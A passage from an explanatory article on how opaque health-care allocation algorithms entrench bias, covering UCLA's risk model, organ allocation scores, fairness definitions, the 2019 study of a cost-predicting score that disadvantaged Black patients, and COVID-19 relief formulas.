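# How Opaque Algorithms and Formulas Entrench Bias in the Allocation of Health Care

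## How scores and formulas decide who gets care

Health systems, insurers and governments rarely have enough nurses, donor organs or money to give every patient everything that might help, and many use algorithms to decide who gets what. An algorithm here is any fixed rule that turns data into a score, a ranking or a decision, from a one-line formula to a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh et al., 2025) counts even an age cut-off for cancer screening as an algorithm, because a rule of any complexity can fail some groups of patients more than others.

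Some of these rules allocate less care to some groups than to others with the same need. This bias is hard to fix when a rule is opaque, meaning that patients, doctors and regulators cannot find out what it predicts or how it treats different groups. The bias becomes entrenched because people seldom challenge a mistake they cannot see, and because the rule's decisions may feed into the data that later rules learn from.

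### From a patient's records to a phone call

UCLA Health, a university health system in Southern California, runs a program in which nurses and social workers phone primary care patients who look likely to end up in the hospital. They go over medicines, help with transport and check that patients can follow their doctors' plans. The staff cannot phone everyone, so UCLA built a model to choose whom to call, which is described in *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024).

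The model uses 144 inputs, called features, from data UCLA already holds on her: demographic and clinical data from her electronic health record, claims from her insurer, and a ranking of how deprived her neighborhood is. The software learned how much each feature matters from past records in which the outcome was already known. It built small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

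A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. UCLA's label is, roughly, an emergency visit or hospital admission within the next twelve months, excluding childbirth and most injuries. UCLA wants to know who needs a nurse's help, but no database records that, so the developers chose a countable outcome as a proxy. According to UCLA's *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model*, UCLA has used a second model since December 2024 to choose among patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. That model's label is a different proxy, how much each patient will cost.

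Suppose the first model gives our patient a score of 52%, meaning a 52% chance of a hospital visit. UCLA's threshold, the score above which a patient gets the care or is at least considered for it, is 35%. The top 5% of patients over the threshold are assigned to a registered nurse or a licensed clinical social worker. The rest get a care coordinator if they had an admission or at least two emergency visits in the past year, and otherwise a member of the clinic's office staff who follows up on missed appointments. Two people with the same score can therefore get quite different help, depending on how often they have already been to the hospital.

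Staff time limits how many patients the tool picks. Each month it selects about 250 of some 480,000 primary care patients, or roughly one in 1,900. It ran quarterly until an award-winning redesign, described in UC Tech News' *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team* (2025).

Staff use their own judgment only late in the process. A nurse reads the woman's chart and talks to her, and in the Medicare Advantage version a doctor can ask for a patient to be moved up the waiting list. But the staff start from the list, so a patient the model scored too low gets no call unless someone speaks up for her. Other systems involve doctors earlier. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial score that hospitals used with two cut-offs. Software automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and primary care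 doctors considered those above the 55th.

Patients left off the list probably miss some benefit. UCLA started its program at different times in different groups of clinics, which let the researchers compare clinics that had started with clinics that had not. Among 3,007 high-risk patients, potentially preventable admissions dropped 27% when the program began, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 44%. There was no clear change in emergency visits.

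A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the event actually happens. If a calibrated model gives a thousand patients a 30% risk, about 300 of them have the event. A model can be calibrated overall but not within groups, for example if it overestimates risk for men and underestimates it for women. Calibration is also measured only against the label, the outcome the model predicts. UCLA's score could be perfectly calibrated for hospital visits and still be a poor guide to need if some very sick people stay away from hospitals.

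### Who writes the rules, and why

UCLA built its own model, but many health systems and insurers buy theirs. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that commercial tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

Donor organs work differently, because a public body makes one rule for the whole country. In the US this is the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing began administering in 1986. A separate committee for each organ settles how to score patients, as Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. For livers, hospitals send in blood results and a formula does the rest. The version that the network adopted in 2002, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease or MELD, was

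MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43

The original MELD score ranked patients waiting for a liver using three blood tests. Creatinine shows how well the kidneys clear waste, bilirubin shows how well the liver does, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with values of 2.0, 3.0 and 1.5 scores about 22 on a scale from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores get priority. The current version, in use since 2023, also includes sodium, albumin (a blood protein) and sex. Researchers had developed a machine-learning alternative years earlier that cut deaths in simulations, but the transplant network chose the formula, partly because people could check and understand it. As of 2025, no machine-learning method for allocating livers had reached clinical use, according to *Transforming liver transplant allocation with artificial intelligence and machine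 learning*.

Public agencies that pay for home care often have an assessor fill in a questionnaire about what a person can do alone, and a formula turns the answers into weekly hours of care. Insurers use written criteria and software, either their own or a vendor's, to review requests for prior authorization, the approval they require before paying for a treatment. Governments also divide health budgets by formula, scoring regions, hospitals or insurance plans rather than individual patients.

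Scarcity is the main reason for having rules. In 2024, 3,710 new candidates joined the US lung transplant list while surgeons transplanted 3,340 donor lungs, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. Speed is another reason, since no team of nurses could read 480,000 charts a month. Rules can also make decisions more consistent. Before US liver scores, priority depended on time on the list and on whether a patient was in intensive care, in an ordinary ward or at home, and a doctor could influence where the patient was cared for. Waiting time largely determined who received lungs until a score replaced the queue in 2005. Between 2004 and 2007, deaths on the lung list fell by 31%, and the median wait dropped from almost three years to less than 141 days. Other changes over the same period may have helped, but the improvement is still a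 fair reason to prefer the score to the queue.

### Less care at equal need

An allocation is biased when members of one group get less care than equally needy members of another, even if nobody intends it.

Researchers usually look for it by holding the score fixed and comparing need. Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, the 2023 report of a panel that two US health agencies convened, call an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. The comparison matters most at the threshold, where a small difference in score changes what a patient gets. The formal condition in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) is

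E(Y | group 1, S = t) = E(Y | group 2, S = t)

Here S is the score, t the threshold and Y the outcome of interest. If Y measures need, the equation holds when patients who barely qualify are equally sick, on average, in both groups. If they average five chronic illnesses in one group and four in the other, the first group has to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify under a score that predicted cost.

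A fair rule must pass this test, but passing it is not enough. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from banking. A bank that wants to refuse minority applicants can base its risk scores on neighborhood alone and ignore income and credit history. The scores may be perfectly calibrated in every group even though the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. A health score based only on postal code could likewise deny care to a very sick person in a healthy district. The score therefore also has to use information that distinguishes needy people from their neighbors.

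### Unequal selection rates

People also use "bias" in a separate sense, for a difference in the share of each group that a rule selects. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lung cancer screening. It used a standard tool to estimate the lung cancer risk of people in a large US screening trial. Doctors recommend a scan when the risk is above 2%, because the expected benefits then outweigh harms such as false alarms and needless biopsies. The estimated risk was above 2% for 74% of Black participants, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants.

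Equalizing the selection rates at 62% would require lowering the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people, and many of them would get scans likely to do more harm than good. The threshold for Black people would rise to about 2.6%, so those with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a worthwhile scan. The unequal rates are fair here because risk differs between groups, provided the risk estimates are accurate for every group. A gap in selection rates is a good reason to check whether they are.

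### Unequal error rates

A rule can also miss a larger share of the sick people in one group than in another. Among participants with cancer in the same lung data, the 2% threshold missed 44% of Hispanic, 28% of Asian, 13% of White and 10% of Black participants. A gap like this can appear even when every risk estimate is exactly right.

Take an invented disease and a rule that scans everyone whose risk is 5% or more. Each group has 2,000 people.

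| | People at 10% risk | People at 2% risk | Cases found | Cases missed | Share missed | Average score of people with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% | 8.7% |
| Group B | 200 | 1,800 | 20 | 36 | 64% | 4.9% |

The rule gives a scan to everyone at 10% risk and nobody at 2%, whichever group they belong to. It misses a larger share of cases in group B than in group A because most of B's cases occur among its many low-risk members. To equalize the error rates, a hospital would have to scan low-risk people in B or refuse scans to high-risk people in A.

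Error rates can still help show whether a formula understates a group's risk. The official US screening criteria use only age and smoking history, and studies that Coots and colleagues review found that those criteria miss Black people with lung cancer more often than White people. The risk tool missed White people more often. A group with more high-risk members should normally have fewer misses, so the official criteria's higher miss rate for Black people suggests that smoking history alone understates their risk.

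Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict in the table is a general one between calibration within each group and a property they call balance. Balance requires the average score to be the same in both groups among people who turn out to have the condition, and also among people who turn out not to have it. It is a version of equal error rates for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions.

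In the core of the proof, p is the share of a group that has the condition, x is the average score of those who have it, and y is the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Any scoring method therefore fails at least one of the conditions unless p is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect. The same is true of people who assign risks.

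The definition by need still holds as long as need means what the best information shows on the day of the decision. Balance sorts people by what happened to them later, which nobody knew at the time. Two people at 10% risk are equally needy when the doctor has to choose, and a single threshold treats them alike.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes the bias in the cost-predicting score as a lower chance of enrollment at the same level of medical need, whereas Chin's panel compared need at the same score. These comparisons can give different results when a score is noisy. A group that is sicker on average will tend to be a little sicker at any given score, even if the noise is identical for everyone. A small gap at the threshold is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the evidence is much stronger if researchers can also show that equally sick people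 from different groups score differently.

### Race or sex as an input

Leaving race out of a rule can produce unequal care at equal need, although some critics call a rule biased if it includes race. Coots and colleagues trained two simple diabetes models on data from about 18,000 Americans. Both used age and body mass index, but only one also used race and ethnicity. The model without race put Asian patients' risk too low and White patients' too high, so at the usual 1.5% threshold it failed to recommend a blood test for some high-risk Asian patients. The practical effect was small. The two models gave the same advice for 94% of people, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that a test made little difference to them. The researchers estimated the overall gain from using race at 0.2%, and left open whether that outweighs the risk of stigma.

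The case for including sex in the liver formula is clearer. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so the original formula gave them fewer points than their illness warranted. The 2023 version adds 1.33 points for female patients, and early work estimated that it would prevent at least 20 waiting-list deaths a year.

The US index of donor kidney quality rated kidneys from Black donors as about 20% more likely to fail, all else equal, which led hospitals to discard more of them. When researchers removed race from the index, its ability to rank kidneys by risk barely changed, falling from 0.640 to 0.639 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The longest debate has been over the use of race in formulas for kidney function. The commercial score in the 2019 study was biased even though it did not use race. Researchers can therefore tell little about bias from whether a formula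 uses race until they compare the care patients receive with the care they need.

### Which need?

That comparison requires agreement about what need is, which doesn't exist in transplantation. Livers go first to the patients whose scores show the highest risk of dying without a transplant, even if a healthier patient would live longer with the organ. For kidneys, the network matches the best fifth of donor organs to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Lung allocation combines the two aims. Dale and colleagues conclude that the US scores rest on inconsistent ethical standards. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (2025) explains that favoring the people closest to death reduces the total years of life gained, while maximizing life-years routinely passes over the sickest.

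The weights can also change. The published US lung score gave 25% of its points to expected one-year survival on the waiting list. In 2026 the network raised the weight on placement efficiency, which favors shorter trips for the organ, from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights in proportion, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, had found that hospitals were receiving more lungs out of the official order. An anonymous commenter on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* objected that the change puts geography above medical urgency.

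Extra-care programs have the same problem, though it is less obvious. They aim to help the patients who will benefit most, but nobody can observe benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the sickest will benefit most. That is often reasonable, but a nurse's phone call may make no difference to a dying patient, while it might keep a less sick one out of the hospital.

Whether an allocation counts as biased can depend on how need is defined. In the kidney survival score, a lower number means longer predicted survival, and each year of age past 25 adds 0.047 points for a patient without diabetes. A 60-year-old therefore scores 1.41 points higher than a 30-year-old with the same history, and has much less chance of getting one of the best kidneys. The older patient gets less care at equal need if need means how urgently a person must get off dialysis, but not if it means years of life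 to gain, because the two patients' needs then differ.

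## Predicting cost in place of need

Health systems that offer extra help want to rank patients by need, but many of their models predict cost. Insurance claims record what each patient cost, and sick people usually cost more than healthy people. But when one group gets less care than another for the same illnesses, its members cost less, and a model that predicts cost accurately ranks them as if they were healthier.

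*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organizations that use such scores, calls this error label choice bias. It distinguishes an algorithm's ideal target, what it should predict, from its actual target, or label. Bias arises when the mismatch between the two is worse for one group than for another. A model can also have the right target and still do badly for some patients. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate in Black patients, probably because their makers relied mostly on data from White patients. In their work with dozens of organizations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found wrong targets to be far more common.

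### How an accurate score goes wrong

Let X stand for everything in a patient's record, C for what the patient will cost next year and N for need. Cost and need have to be in the same units, so take N to be what the patient's care would cost if everyone with the same illnesses received the same care. A model trained on cost gives each patient the score

S = E[C | X]

which is the average cost of patients with that record. The program wants E[N | X], their average need. The two differ by E[C − N | X], the average amount by which spending exceeds need or falls short of it.

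If spending fell short of need by the same amount for everyone, the ranking of patients would not change. Label choice bias arises when the shortfall differs by group. Autor (2025) points out in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* that the errors can cancel out. Spending can be above need for White patients and below it for Black patients, yet match need on average across the population.

Now suppose the score is perfectly calibrated for cost within each group, so that patients with score t go on to cost t on average, whichever group they belong to. Their average need is

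E[N | S = t, group] = t − E[C − N | S = t, group]

When an algorithm scores patients by predicted cost, patients with the same score can have different needs. If spending matches need for group A but falls $1,000 short of need for group B, group B's patients need $1,000 more care than group A's patients with the same score. Predicting cost more accurately cannot close that gap, because group B's costs understate its need.

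### Eight patients and four places

Two invented groups, A and B, each have four patients, with 2, 3, 4 and 5 chronic conditions. Each patient is labeled by group and number of conditions, so A5 is the patient in group A with five conditions. The health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on patients in A and $1,400 on patients in B. Each patient's spending is the same every year, so a model with last year's spending as an input can predict next year's exactly. The program has four places.

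| Patient | Conditions | Recorded cost | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 5 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A4 | 4 | $8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B5 | 5 | $7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | 3 | $6,000 | Yes | No |
| B4 | 4 | $5,600 | No | Yes |
| B3 | 3 | $4,200 | No | No |
| A2 | 2 | $4,000 | No | No |
| B2 | 2 | $2,800 | No | No |

Ranking by cost leaves out B4, who is sicker than A3. Ranking by need gives two places to each group. The last place under the cost ranking goes to a patient who costs $6,000, a level that someone in A reaches with three conditions but someone in B would reach only with more than four.

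Deleting the group column from the data does not remove this bias. Each patient's past spending already reflects how much the health system spends on people in their group, so the model still reproduces the difference in spending between groups.

A model given only the number of conditions does better here. It would predict the average cost of $1,700 per condition for everyone, which is too high for every patient in B and too low for every patient in A. But it would rank the eight patients by need and admit A5, B5, A4 and B4.

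*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves a general version of this result for models that predict a proxy and in which a newly added input has a simple linear effect. Adding the input makes predictions of need worse if, among patients who are alike on the existing inputs, it is unrelated to need or related to need in the opposite direction from its relation to the proxy. This applies to past spending in the example because, among patients with the same number of conditions, it predicts cost but is unrelated to illness.

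The same researchers tried this on a synthetic copy of the data from the 2019 study of a commercial score. They trained one cost model on 150 inputs and another on 128 inputs that excluded past costs and demographic variables. At every program size they tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

Their finding qualifies a warning in the *Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a model with a biased proxy as its target "will be biased regardless of the input variables you include." The choice of inputs can evidently shrink the bias. But to choose inputs this way, a developer has to assume how each one relates to need, which is missing from the data. Where a better label exists, training on it is simpler.

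### The 2019 study

Obermeyer and colleagues found the pattern in a score that hospitals across the United States were using. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they found it by accident while studying whether extra-care programs work. Their data covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

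Outsiders almost never see as much of a commercial algorithm as these researchers did. They had its scores and its inputs, which were a year of insurance claims with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The inputs did not include race. The researchers knew the algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. They also had the hospital's health records, including blood tests and blood pressure readings, to check how sick patients were. They had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

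The scores and costs alone would not have revealed the bias. Someone with only the scores would have found Black patients at the 52nd percentile on average and White patients at the 50th, which looks like no problem. Adding the costs would have shown that the score was well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

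Health records showed that at the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse-controlled diabetes and blood pressure, more severe kidney failure and worse anemia. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates and the gap in blood pressure to a 7.6% difference.

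A noisy score can produce some gap of this kind when one group is sicker on average, so it matters more how the label itself, cost, differs between equally sick patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses.

White patients in the sample averaged 1.2 active illnesses and $7,540 in costs, while Black patients averaged 1.9 illnesses and $8,442. Dividing costs by illnesses gives about $6,300 per illness for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients, a ratio close to the one in the eight-patient example. These figures are rough because people with no chronic illness also have medical costs.

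The types of spending also differed by race. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. One cause is that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments, even with insurance, because of transport, work or child care. The relationship between doctors and patients also matters. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The researchers could not say how much each cause contributed.

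The bias seems to extend beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a nationally representative US survey and found the same bias in models trained to predict high spending.

To estimate how many more Black patients a fair score would have selected, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those marked for automatic enrollment from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is probably higher than an unbiased algorithm would produce, although press coverage usually presented it as that result. The simulation ranked people by the illnesses they turned out to have in the year the program would run, which a real algorithm can only predict.

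### Three labels

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data without using race, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They tested the models on the remaining third of the data. The table gives the share of all costs, and of all flare-ups, that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

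| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ modestly in how well they find expensive or sick patients, and a developer could have defended any of them, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. A developer who compared the three only on overall accuracy would have had no reason to think the choice mattered much for race. For this reason, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this kind of bias as harder to detect than others.

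After finishing this work, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment used the maker's data and does not show how a product with the new label performed in hospitals.

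### What the doctors changed

The study did not name the score's maker, Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group. Optum sells the score as part of its Impact Pro product. The company told Nature that the researchers' conclusion was "misleading," because hospitals are meant to use the cost model alongside other information and, most importantly, the doctor's expertise.

Doctors considered everyone who scored above the 55th percentile for the program, and the study tested how much their judgment corrected the algorithm's bias. The program enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have made the group 29.2% Black.

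Adding that prediction to the existing score would have helped almost as much. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have made the group 26.9% Black, and those patients would have accounted for about twice as many of the population's active conditions as the patients the program actually enrolled. Doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the data do not show, and eligibility also depended on things like which clinic a patient used. Still, the doctors' judgment removed very little of the bias at this hospital.

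### The case for cost

Cost is a convenient label. Insurers record it in the same units for everyone they cover, and in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says it needs no cleaning and efficiently summarizes a person's many health needs. The industry also evaluates algorithms by how well they predict cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used ones in 2016. The drop from 16.5% to 12.1% in the first column of the table suggests that a vendor that switched to a health label would have scored worse in that comparison.

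A better argument for predicting cost is that these programs exist partly to save money, so they should reach the people who will cost the most. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost to stand in for need from developers who want to predict cost itself in order to reduce it. For the second group, cost is the ideal target. But a hospital that uses their model should not tell patients and doctors that the program goes to those who need it most.

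Total cost is a poor choice of label even for saving money. Extra-care programs save money by preventing crises that put people in the hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and home care. The savings are therefore in avoidable costs. Patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for patients selected by the total-cost model. The share of selected patients who were Black was also higher, at 21.0% compared with 14.1%. Patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for nearly as much avoidable cost as those selected by the total-cost model.

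Predicting who will be expensive is also different from predicting whose costs a nurse can reduce. *Impactability Modeling* (2022) studied one group of Medicare providers that share responsibility for their patients' spending. It found that case management reduced payments and unplanned hospital visits only among high-risk patients whom a separate score had marked as likely to benefit.

Some cost models also mispredict cost itself. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) examined 2.6 million people in six states who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A standard risk model predicted too little spending for Black patients and too much for White patients, by $11 to $46 a month depending on the group. A machine-learning model reduced the errors to between $5 and $25. If a program used such a model to choose patients, these errors would add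 to any existing gap between spending and need.

### Are diagnoses any better?

Training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost could replace one biased label with another. A condition gets into the record when a doctor diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. A model trained to predict diagnoses can be perfectly calibrated for them and still underestimate everyone's true risk, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

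How much this matters depends on how many illnesses go unrecorded, because a label with a small enough bias can still put people in the right order. In the eight-patient example, suppose doctors record every condition in group A and only 90% of those in group B. B4 then counts as 3.6 conditions, still ahead of A3, and the program admits the right four people. B4 loses the place only if doctors record less than three-quarters of group B's conditions. Ranking by cost failed in the example because the health system spent 70% as much on B as on A, just below that threshold.

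If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the 2019 study understated the gap, and even the model trained on chronic conditions selected too few Black patients. The blood tests support the finding of a gap because they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone still has to order them. The possible undercount of illness is a reason to look for a better label than chronic conditions, but it does not support using cost.

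Avoidable cost could instead overstate how sick some people are, because those who cannot get an appointment may go to an emergency room for things a family doctor would handle. That may be acceptable if the program is meant to connect such people with regular care.

A 2025 paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested the choice of label with a different method, which compares how readily a model learns about each group. Among high-risk patients, the Black and White groups differed by 0.47 on the method's scale when the label was total cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero. Differences between the groups remained among lower-risk patients even with that label.

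Obermeyer himself told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, and that the hard part is deciding which variable.

### Since 2019

On October 25, 2019, the day after the study came out online, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that they called the results unlawful in New York, whether or not they were intended. UnitedHealth responded that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The researchers agreed that it predicted cost well but objected that hospitals were using it to identify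 sick patients. Neither the state nor the company appears to have published an outcome of the inquiry.

The New York financial regulator returned to the subject in July 2024, when it told insurers to test AI systems and outside consumer data for unfair discrimination before using them, and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect on some group, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The instructions concern underwriting (whom an insurer covers) and pricing, according to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024), so they do not address how a hospital picks patients for a nursing program.

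Other vendors responded by defending their products. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, applied the study's definition of racial bias to two of its models for Medicare patients and found no sign of it. Both models work from diagnoses. If that means they leave out past spending, the result fits the finding that cost models do better without it, but a vendor's test of its own product is modest evidence. Arcadia, a competitor of Optum's, said its score combines predicted total cost with predicted avoidable emergency visits and unplanned admissions. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

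According to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, the researchers offered free help to anyone who wanted to remove bias from a health algorithm. The *Playbook* reported in 2021 that its team had since replicated the study with other partners.

Obermeyer and colleagues had hoped to work with the company, without pay, to build better labels into a later version of Impact Pro. In 2021 UnitedHealth Group announced that a working group was reviewing its clinical algorithms for bias. In the announcement, the company supported removing race from a formula for kidney function, which concerns the formula's inputs rather than what it predicts, and did not mention Impact Pro. Optum appears never to have said publicly whether it changed the label, so a hospital that buys the score has to ask, and asking may not be enough. In a scenario that the *Playbook* uses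 to teach auditors, the manager in charge of the score answers that it predicts "risk," and the auditor learns that it predicts cost only from the vendor's promotional material.

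## Records that show care received, not illness

Cost is one of many quantities in health data that depend on how much care a person gets. Most entries in a medical record exist because the patient reached a clinic and someone wrote down a diagnosis, ordered a test or sent a bill. A person who rarely reaches a clinic has few entries, whether healthy or very ill. A rule that treats a thin record as a sign of good health therefore gives less to people who already get less care. The same can happen to a hospital or a whole district.

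### Relief in proportion to past revenue

In 2020 Congress set aside $178 billion to help US health care providers through the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to distribute the money quickly, and it already knew what hospitals earned. CEPR's *Curbing Inequities in the Distribution of Emergency Relief* describes how HHS divided the first $50 billion according to each provider's 2019 Medicare payments and then its net patient revenue, the money it collects for treating patients.

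Suppose two hospitals each admit 10,000 patients a year with the same mix of illnesses. Most patients at the first have private insurance, which pays an average of $15,000 per admission. Most at the second have Medicaid or no insurance, and the hospital collects an average of $9,000. Revenue is $150 million at the first and $90 million at the second, so relief worth 2% of revenue gives the first $3 million and the second $1.8 million for the same work. The gap widens if doctors at the second hospital also do less for patients with the same diagnosis.

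The actual payments followed this pattern. The *Becker's Hospital Review* article *Hospitals with larger margins received more federal bailout funds* reported an analysis of more than 4,500 hospitals by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research group. The 10 percent of hospitals with the highest share of revenue from private insurance received $44,321 per bed, more than twice as much as the 10 percent with the lowest share.

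Pragya Kakani, Amitabh Chandra and two researchers from the 2019 study of the cost-predicting score, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, tested whether race made a difference. In *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (2020), they compared relief money per resident in the US counties with the highest share of Black residents and in all other counties. They then compared need, measured by COVID-19 cases, underlying conditions that make the disease more dangerous, and the finances of local hospitals.

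The counties with the most Black residents received more money per resident ($506 against $380), according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). But among counties with the same funding, those with the most Black residents had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial shape. NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* reports that the disparity was greatest among counties that received a lot of money per resident. "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding," Kakani said in BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*.

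Black communities received more money per resident, but the extra money fell short of what their COVID-19 cases, underlying illness and hospital finances called for. Part of it came from separate grants to places with many cases. Looking only at dollars per resident would therefore give the false impression that the formula favored Black communities.

There is a reasonable case for using revenue. Congress wanted the fund to replace income that hospitals lost when they postponed other treatment, and to pay for the pandemic itself. A hospital that normally earns more loses more when its operating rooms close. Past revenue is a fair guide to that loss but a poor guide to how many COVID-19 patients a hospital will soon receive. HHS used one formula for both purposes when it distributed the first $50 billion. Congress had also told HHS to use the most efficient payment systems practicable, which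 favored data it already had.

HHS later sent money to particular kinds of hospital, such as those with many COVID-19 admissions. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023) examined about $44 billion of these payments. It used Medicare claims to work out which neighborhoods each hospital served, then calculated relief per resident. In rural areas, neighborhoods where more than 15% of residents were Hispanic received about 16% less per person than neighborhoods where fewer than 5% were. Outside rural areas, they received about 6% less, while neighborhoods with more than 15% Black residents received about 32% more than those with under 5%. The poverty rate made no meaningful difference.

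These comparisons of money per person do not adjust for need, so the 32% is compatible with the finding by Kakani and colleagues. The inspector general could not examine the general payments, which included the first $50 billion, in the same way because HHS had paid them to parent companies and no data existed on how much each hospital within a chain received. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021), which covered 2,709 hospitals and payments through early February 2021, also found mixed results. Hospitals received meaningfully more if they served communities with a very high share of Black residents or earned a lot from Medicaid for their size.

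### Paying hospitals for the poor patients they admit

The emergency formula was written in a hurry, but an older US program has a similar flaw. Medicare and Medicaid make about $24 billion a year in "disproportionate share" payments to hospitals that treat many low-income patients. The formulas rely largely on measures such as the share of admitted patients who have Medicaid, which leaves out poor people who never get to the hospital.

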